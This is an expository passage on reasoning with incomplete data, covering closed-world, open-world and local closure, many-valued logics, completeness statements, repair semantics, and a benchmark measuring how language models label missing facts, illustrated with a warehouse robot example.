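Storing a status for each atom also loses information. Suppose a turnstile in the passage shows that exactly one of bays B and C is occupied. Two models remain, and in both of them one of the two bays is empty. But person(bay B) and person(bay C) are both still unknown. A system that stores only these two labels cannot distinguish a warehouse where one of the bays is guaranteed to be free from one without that guarantee.

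However, Ciucci and colleagues prove that the definite values of Kleene's logic never conflict with what is true across the models that fit the known atoms. Its only fault is that it returns ½ too often. This doesn't happen for queries built from positive atoms with "and" and "or", as long as the record settles atoms one at a time. It happens for queries that mix an atom with its own negation, so rewording a query can change its answer. For example, "A person is in C or in A" has the value 1, because the record settles A. "A person is in C, or else C is empty and a person is in A" is true in exactly the same models, but it has the value ½.

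Kleene's rules are fast to evaluate, which is one reason SQL, the standard language for querying databases, uses them. In SQL, comparing a null with anything gives "unknown". Libkin considers a table with a single null and a query for the values that are at most zero or greater than zero. Every number satisfies that condition, but SQL returns nothing.

SQL can also return false answers, which Kleene's rules alone would not do. Suppose table R contains 1 and table S contains a single null. A query can look for the values the two tables share by selecting the values in R that are not among "the values in R that are not in S". SQL evaluates the inner part first. Whether 1 is missing from S is unknown, so SQL drops 1 and the inner list is empty. Since 1 is not in the empty list, the query returns 1. This answer is wrong if the null stands for 2, because the tables then share no values. The error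 arises because SQL treats "unknown" as "false" when it drops the undecided row, and the outer "not" then turns "false" into "true".

Libkin's repair keeps all three outcomes until the end of the query, and treats as undecided some comparisons that SQL counts as false. Under the closed-world reading of nulls, every answer it returns is certain. It misses some certain answers in exchange for speed, because finding all of them is coNP-complete for common versions of the problem, and no known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case. In *Do We Need Many-Valued Logics for Incomplete Information?*, Console and colleagues (2019) defend Kleene's logic for combining simple statements, because it is the largest logic of its kind that preserves the standard rules for optimising queries. But they prove that for full database queries, extra truth values add no expressive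 power to two-valued logic.

Requiring a statement to be true in every model may seem too strict, and an engineer might settle for a majority. Take the motion sensor's report that somebody is in bay B or bay C. Of the three models, two have a person in B and two have a person in C, but only one has people in both. By majority vote, B is occupied, C is occupied, and it is false that both are. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, use the same pattern to show how majorities can contradict themselves. Their subject is vague language, with competing interpretations of a word in the role of models. They prove that unanimity is the only method that satisfies five conditions:

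1. The method accepts any combination of classical interpretations.
2. Whatever follows from its overall truths is also an overall truth.
3. If all the interpretations agree on everything, it keeps their verdict.
4. The overall status of a sentence depends only on how the interpretations evaluate that sentence.
5. Every interpretation can make a difference in some case.

The second condition matters most for a robot, which may have to combine several conclusions before it moves. The two subjects are parallel only in form. Ciucci and colleagues point out that competing interpretations of a vague word have equal standing, whereas only one model matches the actual state of the bays.

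### Belnap's four values

If one camera's software records person(bay A) and another's records ¬person(bay A), the knowledge base has no model and entails every statement. In *How a Computer Should Think* (1977), Nuel Belnap proposed a four-valued logic that a computer could use in such cases. *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024) explains the values as records of what people or other sources have told the computer about a statement: that it is true, that it is false, both, or neither. The two cameras give person(bay A) the value "both", while person(bay C) has the value "neither" because there are no reports about bay C.

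*Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) gives rules for combining statements. The rules track support for truth and support for falsity separately. The truth of "p and q" is supported if the truth of both parts is supported, and its falsity is supported if the falsity of at least one part is. The truth of "p or q" is supported if the truth of at least one part is supported, and its falsity is supported if the falsity of both parts is. "Not" swaps the two kinds of support. A contradiction about bay A therefore does not spread to statements about the rest of the warehouse.

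| Record | Statement | Entailment | Kleene | Belnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in A | Person in A | yes | 1 | true |
| Nothing about C | Person in C | unknown | ½ | neither |
| Nothing about C | Person in C or no person in C | yes | ½ | neither |
| Nothing about C | Person in C and no person in C | no | ½ | neither |
| Conflicting reports about A | Person in A | yes, and so is its negation | no value for conflict | both |

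Belnap's logic has the same problem as Kleene's with "person in C or no person in C", and its fourth value adds another. When the reports about A conflict and there are none about C, the statement "there are people in both A and C" gets the value plain "false". One report supports the falsity of the first part, which is enough to support the falsity of the whole. Nothing supports the truth of the second part, so nothing supports the truth of the whole. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which includes this rule in a formalisation checked by the proof assistant Lean, describes the result as pessimistic. In the warehouse, however, the result is incautious, because it suggests that at least one of the two bays is free when both may be occupied.

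Didier Dubois argues in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* that Belnap's logic confuses truth values with states of information. Belnap's own reading partly answers this objection. If "false" means only that some report counts against the statement and the reports together do not support it, then the value is correct. A robot goes wrong when it treats that value as a description of the bays.

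The four values are easier to justify when they only label individual atoms and don't have to be combined. Used this way, they distinguish two problems that need different remedies. "Both" for bay A means that somebody should find out which camera is wrong, while "neither" for bay C means that somebody should point a camera at it.

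## Closing only the parts known to be complete

In local closure, an engineer declares certain predicates complete, or closed, and leaves the rest open. If the knowledge base neither entails nor refutes an atom, the atom counts as false when its predicate is closed and stays unknown when its predicate is open. For example, if a warehouse has a complete list of its bays but an incomplete record of who is standing in them, the engineer can close the predicate for bays and leave the predicate for who is in them open. Closing every predicate gives the closed-world assumption, and closing none gives the open-world assumption.

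In *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates*, Lutz, Seylan and Wolter (2018) consider only models in which each closed predicate holds of exactly the things that the data list for it. A certain answer must hold in all of these models. Other definitions apply the rules first and close the predicates afterwards, which can give a different result. Suppose person is closed, a rule puts a person in any bay where a badge registers, and the data contain badge(bay C) but not person(bay C). A system that applies the rule first concludes that someone is in bay C. Under the definition by Lutz and colleagues, the rule contradicts the closed list, so no model satisfies both.

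Closing a whole predicate is too coarse for the loading bays. If a guard has checked bay B but nobody has checked bay C, closing the predicate *person* would make both bays count as empty.

### Completeness statements

A completeness statement can close part of a predicate. Darari, Razniewski and Nutt (2014), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements*, write Compl(P | Q) to mean that the data contain every true instance of P that satisfies the condition Q. An engineer could record the fact checked(bay B) and add this statement:

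Compl(person(x) | checked(x))

This has the same effect as recording ¬person(bay B), so bay B is empty while bay C stays unknown. One statement covers every bay the guard checks, without a separate negative fact for each.

These statements are most useful for queries that contain "not". RDF, the web's standard format for facts, has an open-world semantics, but its query language SPARQL treats a missing fact as false when it evaluates a negation. The 2014 paper illustrates the mismatch with a source that is complete for Oscar winners but not for tattoos:

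| Query | Are the returned answers certain? | Could there be other answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar winners | yes | no |
| Oscar winners with tattoos | yes | yes |
| People with tattoos who did not win an Oscar | yes | yes |
| Oscar winners without tattoos | no | no |

The last query returns every winner with no recorded tattoo, and any of them might have an unrecorded one. In general, the answers to "P but not N" are certain if the source is complete for N among the things that satisfy P. If it is also complete for P, no answers are missing. For the query "which bays have no person in them?", a complete record of the people in the listed bays makes every answer certain, and a complete list of bays ensures that the answer includes bay D. A robot relying on an incomplete record of people could hit someone, whereas an incomplete list of bays would only make it miss a bay it could have used.

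A program can also combine several completeness statements. Darari, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment*, use the example of a fictional space mission, Apollo 99, with two recorded crew members, Tony and Ted. Tony has one recorded child, Toby, and Ted has none. Three statements declare the data complete for the crew, for Tony's children and for Ted's children. To check whether the query "which crew members have which children?" has a complete answer, the program first replaces "crew member" with Tony and Ted, since the crew list is complete. It drops Ted, because his list of children is complete and empty. Tony's complete list contains only Toby, so the single answer, Tony and Toby, is complete.

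This check is computationally hard in general. Its complexity class, Π₂ᵖ, is believed to be harder than NP and coNP. Darari and colleagues therefore built an index for simple statements that cover one property of one thing, such as Ted's children. They tested it on about 100 million facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers edit, with around 1.7 million completeness statements that they generated for the test. Without the index, one step of the check took about 20 minutes. With it, the whole check took 0.8 to 35 milliseconds for queries with complete answers, depending on the type of query.

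A count can establish completeness, as a direct declaration can. Razniewski and colleagues call "218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics" a cardinality assertion. If a knowledge base lists 218 winners and all the entries are correct, the list is complete. Likewise, everyone has exactly one birthplace, so a person's list of birthplaces is complete once it has one correct entry.

### Closed predicates and the cost of reasoning by cases

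Closing one predicate can settle questions about another. Suppose the ontology requires every bay to have a worker as supervisor, and the record names no supervisor for bay C. On the open reading, the supervisor could be somebody the record does not mention. If the engineer closes Worker, the result depends on how many workers the data list:

- **One worker, Ana:** Ana supervises bay C in every model, so she is a certain answer.
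- **Two workers, Ana and Ben:** Neither is a certain answer. But if both have first-aid certificates, it is certain that bay C has a supervisor with a certificate.
- **No workers:** The axiom requires a worker and the closed list rules one out, so there is no model and every statement follows.

The case with two workers shows why closure can be slow. The program has to check that the conclusion holds both in Ana's case and in Ben's. Each additional bay of this kind doubles the number of combinations. A well-designed program can often avoid listing them all, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case.

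Lutz and colleagues study how closing predicates affects the difficulty of answering queries as the data grow while the ontology and the query stay the same. They consider queries that join atoms with "and", "or" and "there is a". When all predicates are open, a program can rewrite any such query as an ordinary database query in DL-Lite, a small description logic designed for databases, and can answer it in polynomial time in EL, another small description logic. Closing predicates makes some queries coNP-hard in both logics. It does not raise the worst-case complexity in the much richer logic ALCHI, where answering these queries is in coNP with or without closed predicates and some queries are already coNP-hard when everything is open.

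Lutz and colleagues also prove that, for any DL-Lite or EL ontology and any list of predicates to close, either every query stays easy or at least one is coNP-hard. A program can determine which in polynomial time. The easy cases are exactly those in which closing the predicates changes no answer, unless the data contradict the ontology. An engineer who wants closure to produce new answers must therefore accept that some query will be coNP-hard.

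Perhaps nobody needs that query. For a particular query, closing relations can be useful and take little computation, although no algorithm can recognise all such cases when relations may be closed. Lutz and colleagues identify one large safe group, in which the ontology is in DL-Lite, the query has no existential quantifiers, and no axiom makes an open relation part of a closed one. A program can always rewrite these queries as ordinary database queries.

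Marconi and Rosati (2025), in *Consistent Query Answering over Existential Rules with Open and Closed Predicates*, locate the source of computational difficulty more precisely by separating rules with closed conclusions from rules with open ones. In their example, a university has complete lists of its hired scholars and their contracts, but an incomplete record of scholars' affiliations. The rule "every hired scholar has a contract" can only reveal an error in the data because its conclusion is closed, whereas "every hired scholar is affiliated with this university" has an open conclusion and therefore adds facts.

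How hard a query is to answer depends mainly on the rules that add facts. If each of these rules has a single condition, introduces no unnamed things and is not part of a cycle, an ordinary database query is enough, whatever the rules with closed conclusions require. Rules that introduce unnamed things, such as "there is a supervisor", raise the complexity to coNP even without cycles. If these rules can also form cycles, answering a query can take exponential time, even when each rule has a single condition and the rules with closed conclusions are very simple. The last result does not depend on any unproved conjecture about coNP.

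One way to reduce the computation is to restrict what the unnamed things can be. *Mixed-World Reasoning with Existential Rules under Active-Domain Semantics* limits them to things already named in the data. Reasoning is still intractable in general, but several tasks take polynomial time when each rule has a single condition.

### Validation beside inference

Engineers who use OWL often want to find gaps in their data without giving up open-world inference. The usual tool is SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a web standard for checking RDF data against constraints called shapes. A SHACL validator treats the data it checks as complete. Suppose a shape requires every bay to have a supervisor, and the data list none for bay C. The validator reports a violation, whereas an OWL reasoner given the same requirement infers that bay C has an unnamed supervisor.

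The same difference applies to crate 7. An OWL reasoner infers from the axiom "bay B stores only harmless goods" that crate 7 is harmless. Given a shape with the same content, the validator reports that nobody has recorded crate 7 as harmless, which is the warning the engineer wanted.

If the OWL reasoner runs before validation and writes its conclusions into the data, crate 7 gets the label "harmless" and passes. Ignoring the ontology during validation causes the opposite problem. Suppose a shape requires every supervisor to have had safety training, and the ontology states that everyone with a forklift licence has had it. If the data list only a forklift licence for Ana, a supervisor, the validator reports a violation although she has been trained.

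*SHACL Validation in the Presence of Ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2026) defines what validation should mean when an ontology adds facts, and develops techniques for rewriting this problem as ordinary SHACL validation. Belardinelli and colleagues cite it as evidence that the gap between open-world reasoning and closed-world validation still matters in data systems.

Closed predicates can produce a similar check within a single logic. Lutz and colleagues point out that an axiom containing only closed predicates acts as an integrity constraint. If Supervisor and Trained are both closed, "every supervisor is trained" adds no facts and only requires the data to list every recorded supervisor as trained. If the data violate this constraint, a SHACL validator lists the violations, whereas an ordinary reasoner finds that the knowledge base has no model.

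### Who can know that a source is complete

The safest declarations of completeness come from whoever creates the facts. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of students, who must complete a formal sign-up process to become students. If the university's register is the official record of sign-ups, a missing entry is good evidence that somebody is not enrolled. The same applies to a company's own orders and the players in a major sports league. Nobody has this authority over where people stand in a warehouse, because a person can enter a bay without being recorded.

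Outsiders can sometimes check whether data is complete by comparing it with a better source. Darari and colleagues built COOL-WD, a tool that lets users mark a property of a Wikidata entry as complete, such as the crew of Apollo 11. The researchers suggest that such declarations could also come from domain experts and from text on the web. About 13,000 Wikipedia pages contained the phrase "complete list of" or "list is complete", and the film database IMDb labels some cast lists "verified as complete".

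When nobody can confirm that the data are complete, statistical methods can estimate how much is missing. Razniewski and colleagues describe mark and recapture, a method from biology. If a biologist marks 7 fish, releases them, and later finds marks on 40% of a second catch, the estimated population is 7 / 0.4 = 17.5 fish. Similar methods treat edits to Wikidata as repeated samples of the world. In experiments reported in their survey, these methods converged on the true number of members for five of the eight classes tested.

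In the warehouse, capture-recapture could use two cameras in place of two catches, but it assumes that the cameras detect people independently. A worker crouching behind a pallet may be hidden from both. The two sets of detections then overlap too much, so the estimate of how many people are present is too low and the record looks more complete than it is.

Other methods predict whether an individual entry is complete by combining weak signals, such as whether the entry has stopped changing, whether its subject is famous, and whether it already lists at least one value (the partial completeness assumption). Razniewski and colleagues report F1 scores of 90% to 100% for nine of ten relations. The exception was marriage, because it is hard to predict whether someone has had another spouse. Predictions this accurate can show curators where to look for gaps, but they are a weaker basis for closure,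 because closing an entry wrongly predicted to be complete lets a system conclude that missing true facts are false.

### What a wrong declaration does

Suppose an engineer declares the predicate person complete for bay C, but someone is standing there unrecorded. The system concludes that the bay is empty and lets the robot in. This is the same mistake the closed-world assumption would make, but it now looks like the result of a deliberate check. A wrong declaration can also lead the system to infer positive facts that are false. If the list of workers omits Ben, the system concludes that Ana supervises bay C, when Ben may be the supervisor.

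A declaration can also go out of date. The guard's check of bay B is correct at nine o'clock but may be wrong a minute later if a worker walks in. Darari and colleagues recommend recording who made each declaration, on what evidence and when. A warehouse system could use the recorded time to decide when a declaration expires. A flight schedule can stay closed for a season, but a check of an open bay stays valid only while someone controls the entrance.

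False detections can cause wrong declarations too. Suppose a turnstile counts two people entering the warehouse. The camera mistakes a rucksack in bay A for a person and correctly detects a worker in the office. The record contains two person facts, which matches the count, so the system infers that the record is complete and treats bay C as empty, although the second worker is standing there. Open-world reasoning without the count would have left bay C unknown. Completeness statements depend on the recorded facts being correct, which a perception network does not guarantee.

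Some wrong declarations of completeness contradict the data. In one example from Marconi and Rosati, New York is the only entry in a closed list of cities, and a rule requires every birthplace to be a city. The data record Kim's birthplace as both New York and the USA. Because the USA is not on the list, the knowledge base has no model and therefore entails every statement, even that Tom is a person, although it contains no facts about Tom.

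Their remedy is to answer queries from repairs. A repair is a consistent subset of the data that would become contradictory if any deleted fact were added back, and a statement follows only if it holds in every repair. Here the only repair removes the USA as a birthplace. It still implies that Kim is a person, because one birthplace remains, but it no longer implies anything about Tom.

This works because the closed list was correct. A repair can remove facts but never withdraws the declaration that the list is complete. If Kim's only recorded birthplace were Oslo, and the list had wrongly omitted Oslo, the repair would delete the true birthplace and lose the conclusion that Kim is a person.

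*Consistent Query Answering for Existential Rules with Closed Predicates* (Marconi and Rosati, 2024) shows the same preference for deletion in a hospital database where every predicate is closed. A rule requires each registered patient to have a visit or a hospital stay, but the data contain neither for Kim Lee, who is registered. The repair deletes Kim's registration. With open predicates, the system would instead infer an unrecorded visit or stay. If a doctor saw Kim but forgot to log the visit, that inference would be correct, and the repair would have deleted a real patient's registration.

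### Testing language models on false and unknown

A language model that answers questions from records also has to treat missing facts as either false or unknown. Older tests mostly fix one interpretation. *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,430 conclusions that a model must label true, false or unknown. One set of premises about wild turkeys mentions a turkey called Tom but nobody called Joey, so the correct label for "Joey is a wild turkey" is "unknown". The label would be "false" under the closed-world assumption, but FOLIO doesn't test that interpretation. The newer test in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) also has three labels and one fixed interpretation.

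*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) has separate collections of questions for the closed-world and open-world assumptions. Closed-world questions are labelled true or false, and open-world questions can also be labelled unknown. Only the open-world collection allows negative facts and rules with negative conclusions, so the two collections differ in more than how they treat missing facts.

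ClosureBench, by Belardinelli and colleagues, changes only that treatment. It has 320 scenarios from eight areas, including hospital access, finance and robotics. Each appears under the open-world assumption, the closed-world assumption and local closure, which makes 960 questions. The facts, rules and queried atom are the same in all three versions, and the prompt states which predicates are complete. A program assigns the correct label as follows:

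1. Apply the rules to the positive facts until nothing new follows. If the queried atom is among the results, the label is "true".
2. Otherwise, if the record explicitly negates the atom, the label is "false".
3. Otherwise, the atom is missing. The label is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. Under local closure, it is "false" if the atom's predicate is complete and "unknown" if it is not.

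In the deployment example, the record includes Service F's passed unit tests but not the approval that the rule also requires. "Service F may deploy" is labeled "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. It is also "false" under local closure, because the prompt lists may_deploy itself as complete. If only the approval predicate were complete, the label would be "unknown", because Service F would definitely lack approval but the rule does not exclude other ways to qualify for deployment.

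In the 192 core scenarios, the correct label depends on the closure rule. In the other 128, the controls, the facts settle the answer under every rule. Controls can inflate a model's accuracy. A program that answers "unknown" for every missing atom gets all the controls and half of the core questions right, for an overall accuracy of 70%. The benchmark therefore also has a stricter score, which counts a scenario as correct only if the model answers all three versions correctly. By this measure, the "unknown" program scores 0% on the core scenarios.

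Belardinelli and colleagues tested six models, none of which was among the strongest available in late 2026. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. Core questions under local closure are labeled "complete" if the queried predicate was declared complete and "open" otherwise. The last column comes from a separate test of actions.

| Model | All questions | Core scenarios, all three versions right | Complete, answer "false" | Open, answer "unknown" | Asked when it should have refused |
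|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18 | 18.23 | 4.51 | 52.43 | 45.60 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.38 | 27.60 | 31.60 | 31.25 | 39.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31 | 68.75 | 49.65 | 100.00 | 21.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61 | 77.43 | 62.15 | 100.00 | 21.76 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59 | 78.47 | 56.95 | 100.00 | 23.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86 | 99.31 | 99.65 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

Llama 4 Scout barely beat the program that always answers "unknown" for missing atoms. Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models never closed an open predicate in this test, but they often failed to close a complete one, typically by answering "unknown" when the declaration made the answer "false". About 41 of Mistral Medium's roughly 42 errors per run were of this kind. Its overall accuracy was almost 96%, but it failed on more than two-fifths of the questions that depend on a local declaration.

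Ambiguous questions are unlikely to have caused these errors, since Llama 4 Maverick's score was nearly perfect. But the questions are generated from templates in uniform English, and the prompt always states what is complete, so the results measure whether a model follows a stated closure rule. That is easier than judging whether a real source is complete. If the facts and rules are already in symbolic form, an engineer can run the short labelling program instead of asking a language model.

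The test of actions replaces the three labels with "approve", "deny" and "request information". When the complete records ruled out a request, five of the six models asked for more information instead of denying it in 21% to 46% of cases. This error is cautious, and how serious it is depends on how much harm the delay does.

Another test provides two sources, one complete for certain predicates and one partial. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a missing fact as false in 29.70% of the cases where it should have left it open, an error it never made in the basic test. Mistral Small left the fact open in 77.04% of the cases where a complete source settled it. A model could also give the right label for the wrong reason. Mistral Medium gave the right label 91.58% of the time, but it got the label, the choice of source and the treatment of the missing fact all right only 79.26% of the time.

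The last test changes which predicates are declared complete during a conversation, from none to all to only some. Nearly every model switched from "unknown" to "false" when all predicates were declared complete. The third turn was harder. In half of the 100 conversations, the queried predicate was still declared complete, so the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97.33% of those cases, Mistral Small in 78.67%, Mistral Medium in 33.33%, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 18% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4%, while Llama 4 Maverick never did.

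## The argument that "unknown" is more robust, premise by premise

A knowledge graph is a knowledge base that stores facts as links between things, such as "Leonard Nimoy played Spock". Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, call the open-world assumption the more cautious way to interpret a missing link, and justify it by how incomplete these graphs are. In full, the argument has four premises:

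1. Facts are often missing from a knowledge base.
2. Under the open-world assumption, deleting facts can remove conclusions but never add one.
3. Under the closed-world assumption, deleting a fact can add a false conclusion wherever a rule or query uses negation.
4. A false conclusion costs more than no conclusion.

Logic alone settles what deletion does to each kind of system. How often facts are missing, and what errors cost, depends on the application.

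### How often facts are missing

Nickel and colleagues report that Freebase, a large knowledge graph that volunteers helped build, had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it, although its schema made birthplace mandatory. Everyone was born somewhere, so each gap is a true fact that Freebase lacked. In *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies*, Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau (2018) found that a version of SUMO, a general-purpose ontology, was also missing almost 30% of its structural knowledge.

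Reiter acknowledged that closure presumes total knowledge of the domain, but thought that most applications justify that assumption. The two views concern different sources of data. Reiter's airline writes its own schedule, so it can list every flight, whereas nobody has a complete list of birthplaces for everyone in Freebase. A camera record is more like Freebase because it can also leave out facts.

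### Why deletion never adds an open-world conclusion

Let KB be a knowledge base, and let KB′ be what remains after somebody deletes some of its facts. The proof has three steps:

1. Any model of KB makes every sentence in KB true. KB′ is part of KB, so the same model makes every sentence in KB′ true and is also a model of KB′.
2. Suppose KB′ entails a statement φ. Then φ is true in every model of KB′, and by step 1 these include every model of KB.
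3. So φ is true in every model of KB, which means that KB entails φ.

Every conclusion of the smaller knowledge base was therefore already a conclusion of the larger one. OWL's designers wanted this property, called monotonicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) states it in terms of adding statements: whatever follows from a set of statements also follows from any set that contains it.

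In the warehouse, deleting person(bay A) raises the number of models from four to eight. The robot can no longer conclude that it is forbidden to enter bay A, but it gains no permission to enter any bay. Lists of certain answers behave the same way, because they contain only the answers that hold in every model, so extra models can never add an answer.

If every sentence in the knowledge base is true, the actual warehouse is one of its models and remains one after any deletion. Every conclusion that follows from the remaining sentences is therefore true, so missing facts reduce recall but never precision.

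This guarantee covers only deleted facts. It does not apply when a detector reports a worker in the wrong bay, because that replaces a true fact with a false one. The proof also assumes ordinary entailment, so it does not cover a SPARQL query for bays with no recorded person. Such a query can gain answers when facts disappear, even if the data have open-world semantics.

### How deletion adds a false conclusion under closure

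Suppose a worker is standing in bay A but the camera misses them, so person(bay A) never enters the record. The knowledge base does not entail that atom, so Reiter's definition adds ¬person(bay A), and the entry rule permits the robot to enter.

| Record | Open-world conclusion about entering bay A | Closed-world conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Contains person(bay A) | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lacks person(bay A) | unknown | permitted |

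The monotonicity proof fails here at step 1. Closing the smaller knowledge base adds the negation of the missing fact, so the result is not a subset of the larger closed knowledge base.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a program with the rule that a bird flies unless the program can prove that it is a penguin. If the record lists Tweety as both a bird and a penguin, the program concludes that Tweety does not fly. If the penguin fact is missing but the bird fact remains, the program concludes that Tweety flies.

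Such errors require a negation. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) explains that adding a definite clause (a fact, or a Horn rule with a positive conclusion) to a program of definite clauses cannot remove any of the program's consequences. Deleting one therefore cannot add any. Gaps in a closed-world inventory will cause it to omit suppliers of a part, but never to list a company that does not supply the part.

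Negation can be hard to spot in ordinary wording, however. "Bay B stores only harmless goods" means that bay B contains no harmful goods, and a closed-world system will wrongly conclude this if the record of a drum of solvent there goes missing. "Fewer than three people are in the warehouse" can be wrongly concluded in the same way, because a missing record can make the system undercount the people inside.

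A chain of rules can reverse the effect. Suppose another rule sends a guard to every bay that the robot may not enter. The missing fact about a person then adds a permission for the robot to enter and cancels the guard's visit, which might have revealed the mistake.

Deletion can also correct an error. If the "person" in bay A was actually a rucksack, deleting the fact gives the robot a permission it should already have had.

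### The cost of errors in 1,000 bays

Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 bays, of which 10% hold a person. The cameras don't cover 200 of the bays, including 20 that are occupied. In the other 800, the detector misses 10% of the people and raises a false alarm in 5% of the empty bays.

| | Occupied | Empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never viewed | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Viewed, person reported | 72 | 36 | 108 |
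| Viewed, nobody reported | 8 | 684 | 692 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Closure treats every bay without a reported person as clear, so it clears 892 bays, 28 of them wrongly. A more selective policy clears only the bays that a camera has viewed. It clears 692 bays, 8 of them wrongly, and leaves 200 undecided. This policy is local closure rather than a fully open reading, which would clear no bays from the same record. Leaving the unviewed bays undecided removes 20 errors but none of the 8 that come from the detector.

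Let E be the loss from wrongly clearing a bay and U the loss from leaving one undecided. Closure has a total loss of 28E and the selective policy has 8E + 200U, so the selective policy has the lower loss if 20E > 200U, which means E > 10U. The fully open reading has a total loss of 892U. It beats the selective policy only if 8E > 692U, which means E > 86.5U.

| Policy | Called clear | Wrongly | Undecided | Cost | Cheapest when E is |
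|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 892 | 28 | 0 | 28E | below 10U |
| Close viewed bays only | 692 | 8 | 200 | 8E + 200U | between 10U and 86.5U |
| Leave everything open | 0 | 0 | 892 | 892U | above 86.5U |

Both thresholds follow from one rule. If a bay is occupied with probability p, clearing it leads to an average loss of pE and leaving it open leads to a loss of U, so leaving it open is better when E/U is greater than 1/p. The probability p is 1/10 for an unviewed bay and 8/692 for a bay with a blank scan.

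Suppose an undecided bay takes up a minute of a guard's time. Hitting a person is far worse than losing ten minutes, so the robot should not treat unviewed bays as clear. It is also far worse than losing 86.5 minutes, so one blank scan from this detector is not enough to treat a bay as clear. If the only risk is that a parcel arrives late, treating every undecided bay as clear may be the best policy.

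F1 gives a different ranking because it doesn't account for these costs. Closure's list of clear bays has a precision of 96.9% and a recall of 96%, for an F1 of 0.964. The selective policy raises precision to 98.8% but lowers recall to 76%, so its F1 is 0.859.

The benefit of leaving bays open also depends on the detector's miss rate. At 10%, leaving them open removes 20 of 28 errors. At 36%, roughly the rate on the COCO photographs, it removes 20 of about 49, and at 74%, as in the worse of the two street scenes, it removes 20 of about 79. With a poor detector, most errors occur in bays the camera has viewed.

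Drawing no conclusion is sometimes worse than drawing a false one. Suppose the warehouse sends a fire extinguisher to every bay that the system concludes has none. If closure wrongly implies that bay C has none, the bay gets a spare. If the system draws no conclusion, the bay may be without an extinguisher when a fire starts.

The philosopher John Horty made a similar point about conclusions that a reasoner can reach by either of two conflicting arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts such conclusions when the benefit of drawing them outweighs the harm of an occasional mistake, but would avoid them "when the cost of error rises".

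### False detections

Networks also detect things that are not there. In the 1,000 bays, 36 of the 108 recorded person facts are false, and they keep the robot out of 36 empty bays under all three policies. The argument's guarantee does not cover these errors because it concerns deleted facts, not facts added by false detections.

A false detection can lead an open-world system to conclude that an occupied bay is empty, as it did with the turnstile count, even without a declaration of completeness. Suppose only one worker is on duty at night, so an engineer adds the true axiom that at most one bay is occupied. If the camera mistakes a rucksack in bay A for a person, the knowledge base entails that bay C is empty, even if the worker is standing there.

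### Contradictions

A false detection can also contradict the record. In classical logic, a contradictory knowledge base entails every statement, so one such error would permit the robot to enter every bay.

Open-world systems are more exposed to this than simple closed-world ones, because they need negative facts to grant any permissions, and each negative fact can clash with a false detection. Suppose guards certify 20 bays as empty, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate then views each one. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A closed-world program built from positive facts and acyclic rules, like the warehouse's, always has a model, so it is more robust on this point.

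**Repair semantics.** The usual remedy is to reason from repairs, as Marconi and Rosati do when data contradict a closed list. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diabetic patient whose glucose monitor shows a high level and whose finger-prick test shows a low one. In the ontology, no level is both high and low, and either one counts as a glycaemic crisis. There are two repairs, each keeping one reading.

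Three versions of repair semantics differ in which statements they accept. Brave semantics accepts a statement if it follows from at least one repair. AR semantics, which *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) calls the most natural, requires the statement to follow from every repair. IAR semantics is stricter still and accepts a statement only if it follows from the facts that all the repairs share.

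| Statement | Brave | AR | IAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's glucose is high | yes | no | no |
| The patient's glucose is low | yes | no | no |
| The patient is in a glycaemic crisis | yes | yes | no |

The choice affects what the doctor does next. The patient has passed out, and in this ontology an insulin overdose would explain the coma only if the high reading is correct. Ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood, would explain it under either reading, so it is the only explanation under AR semantics. Haak and colleagues suggest that a cautious doctor should investigate it first.

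If a guard has certified bay A as empty and the camera reports a person there, AR semantics leaves it undecided whether bay A is empty and does not affect conclusions about unrelated bays. Under brave semantics the robot could enter, so brave semantics is a poor basis for action here. But checking whether a fact follows under AR semantics can take a lot of computation. Haak and colleagues list the problem as coNP-complete even for DL-Lite and a small extension of EL.

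Repair semantics is also non-monotonic, so deleting a fact can add a conclusion. If the camera's report about bay A goes missing, only the guard's certificate remains, and it follows that the robot may enter. That conclusion is false if the camera was right.

No sensible method can avoid this. It should permit entry when nothing contradicts the guard's certificate and withhold permission when the camera's report does, so deleting that report must add a permission. Classical entailment stays monotonic only because it grants permission in both cases, since a contradictory record entails everything. The guarantee about missing facts is therefore useful only if the full record, before any deletions, is consistent.

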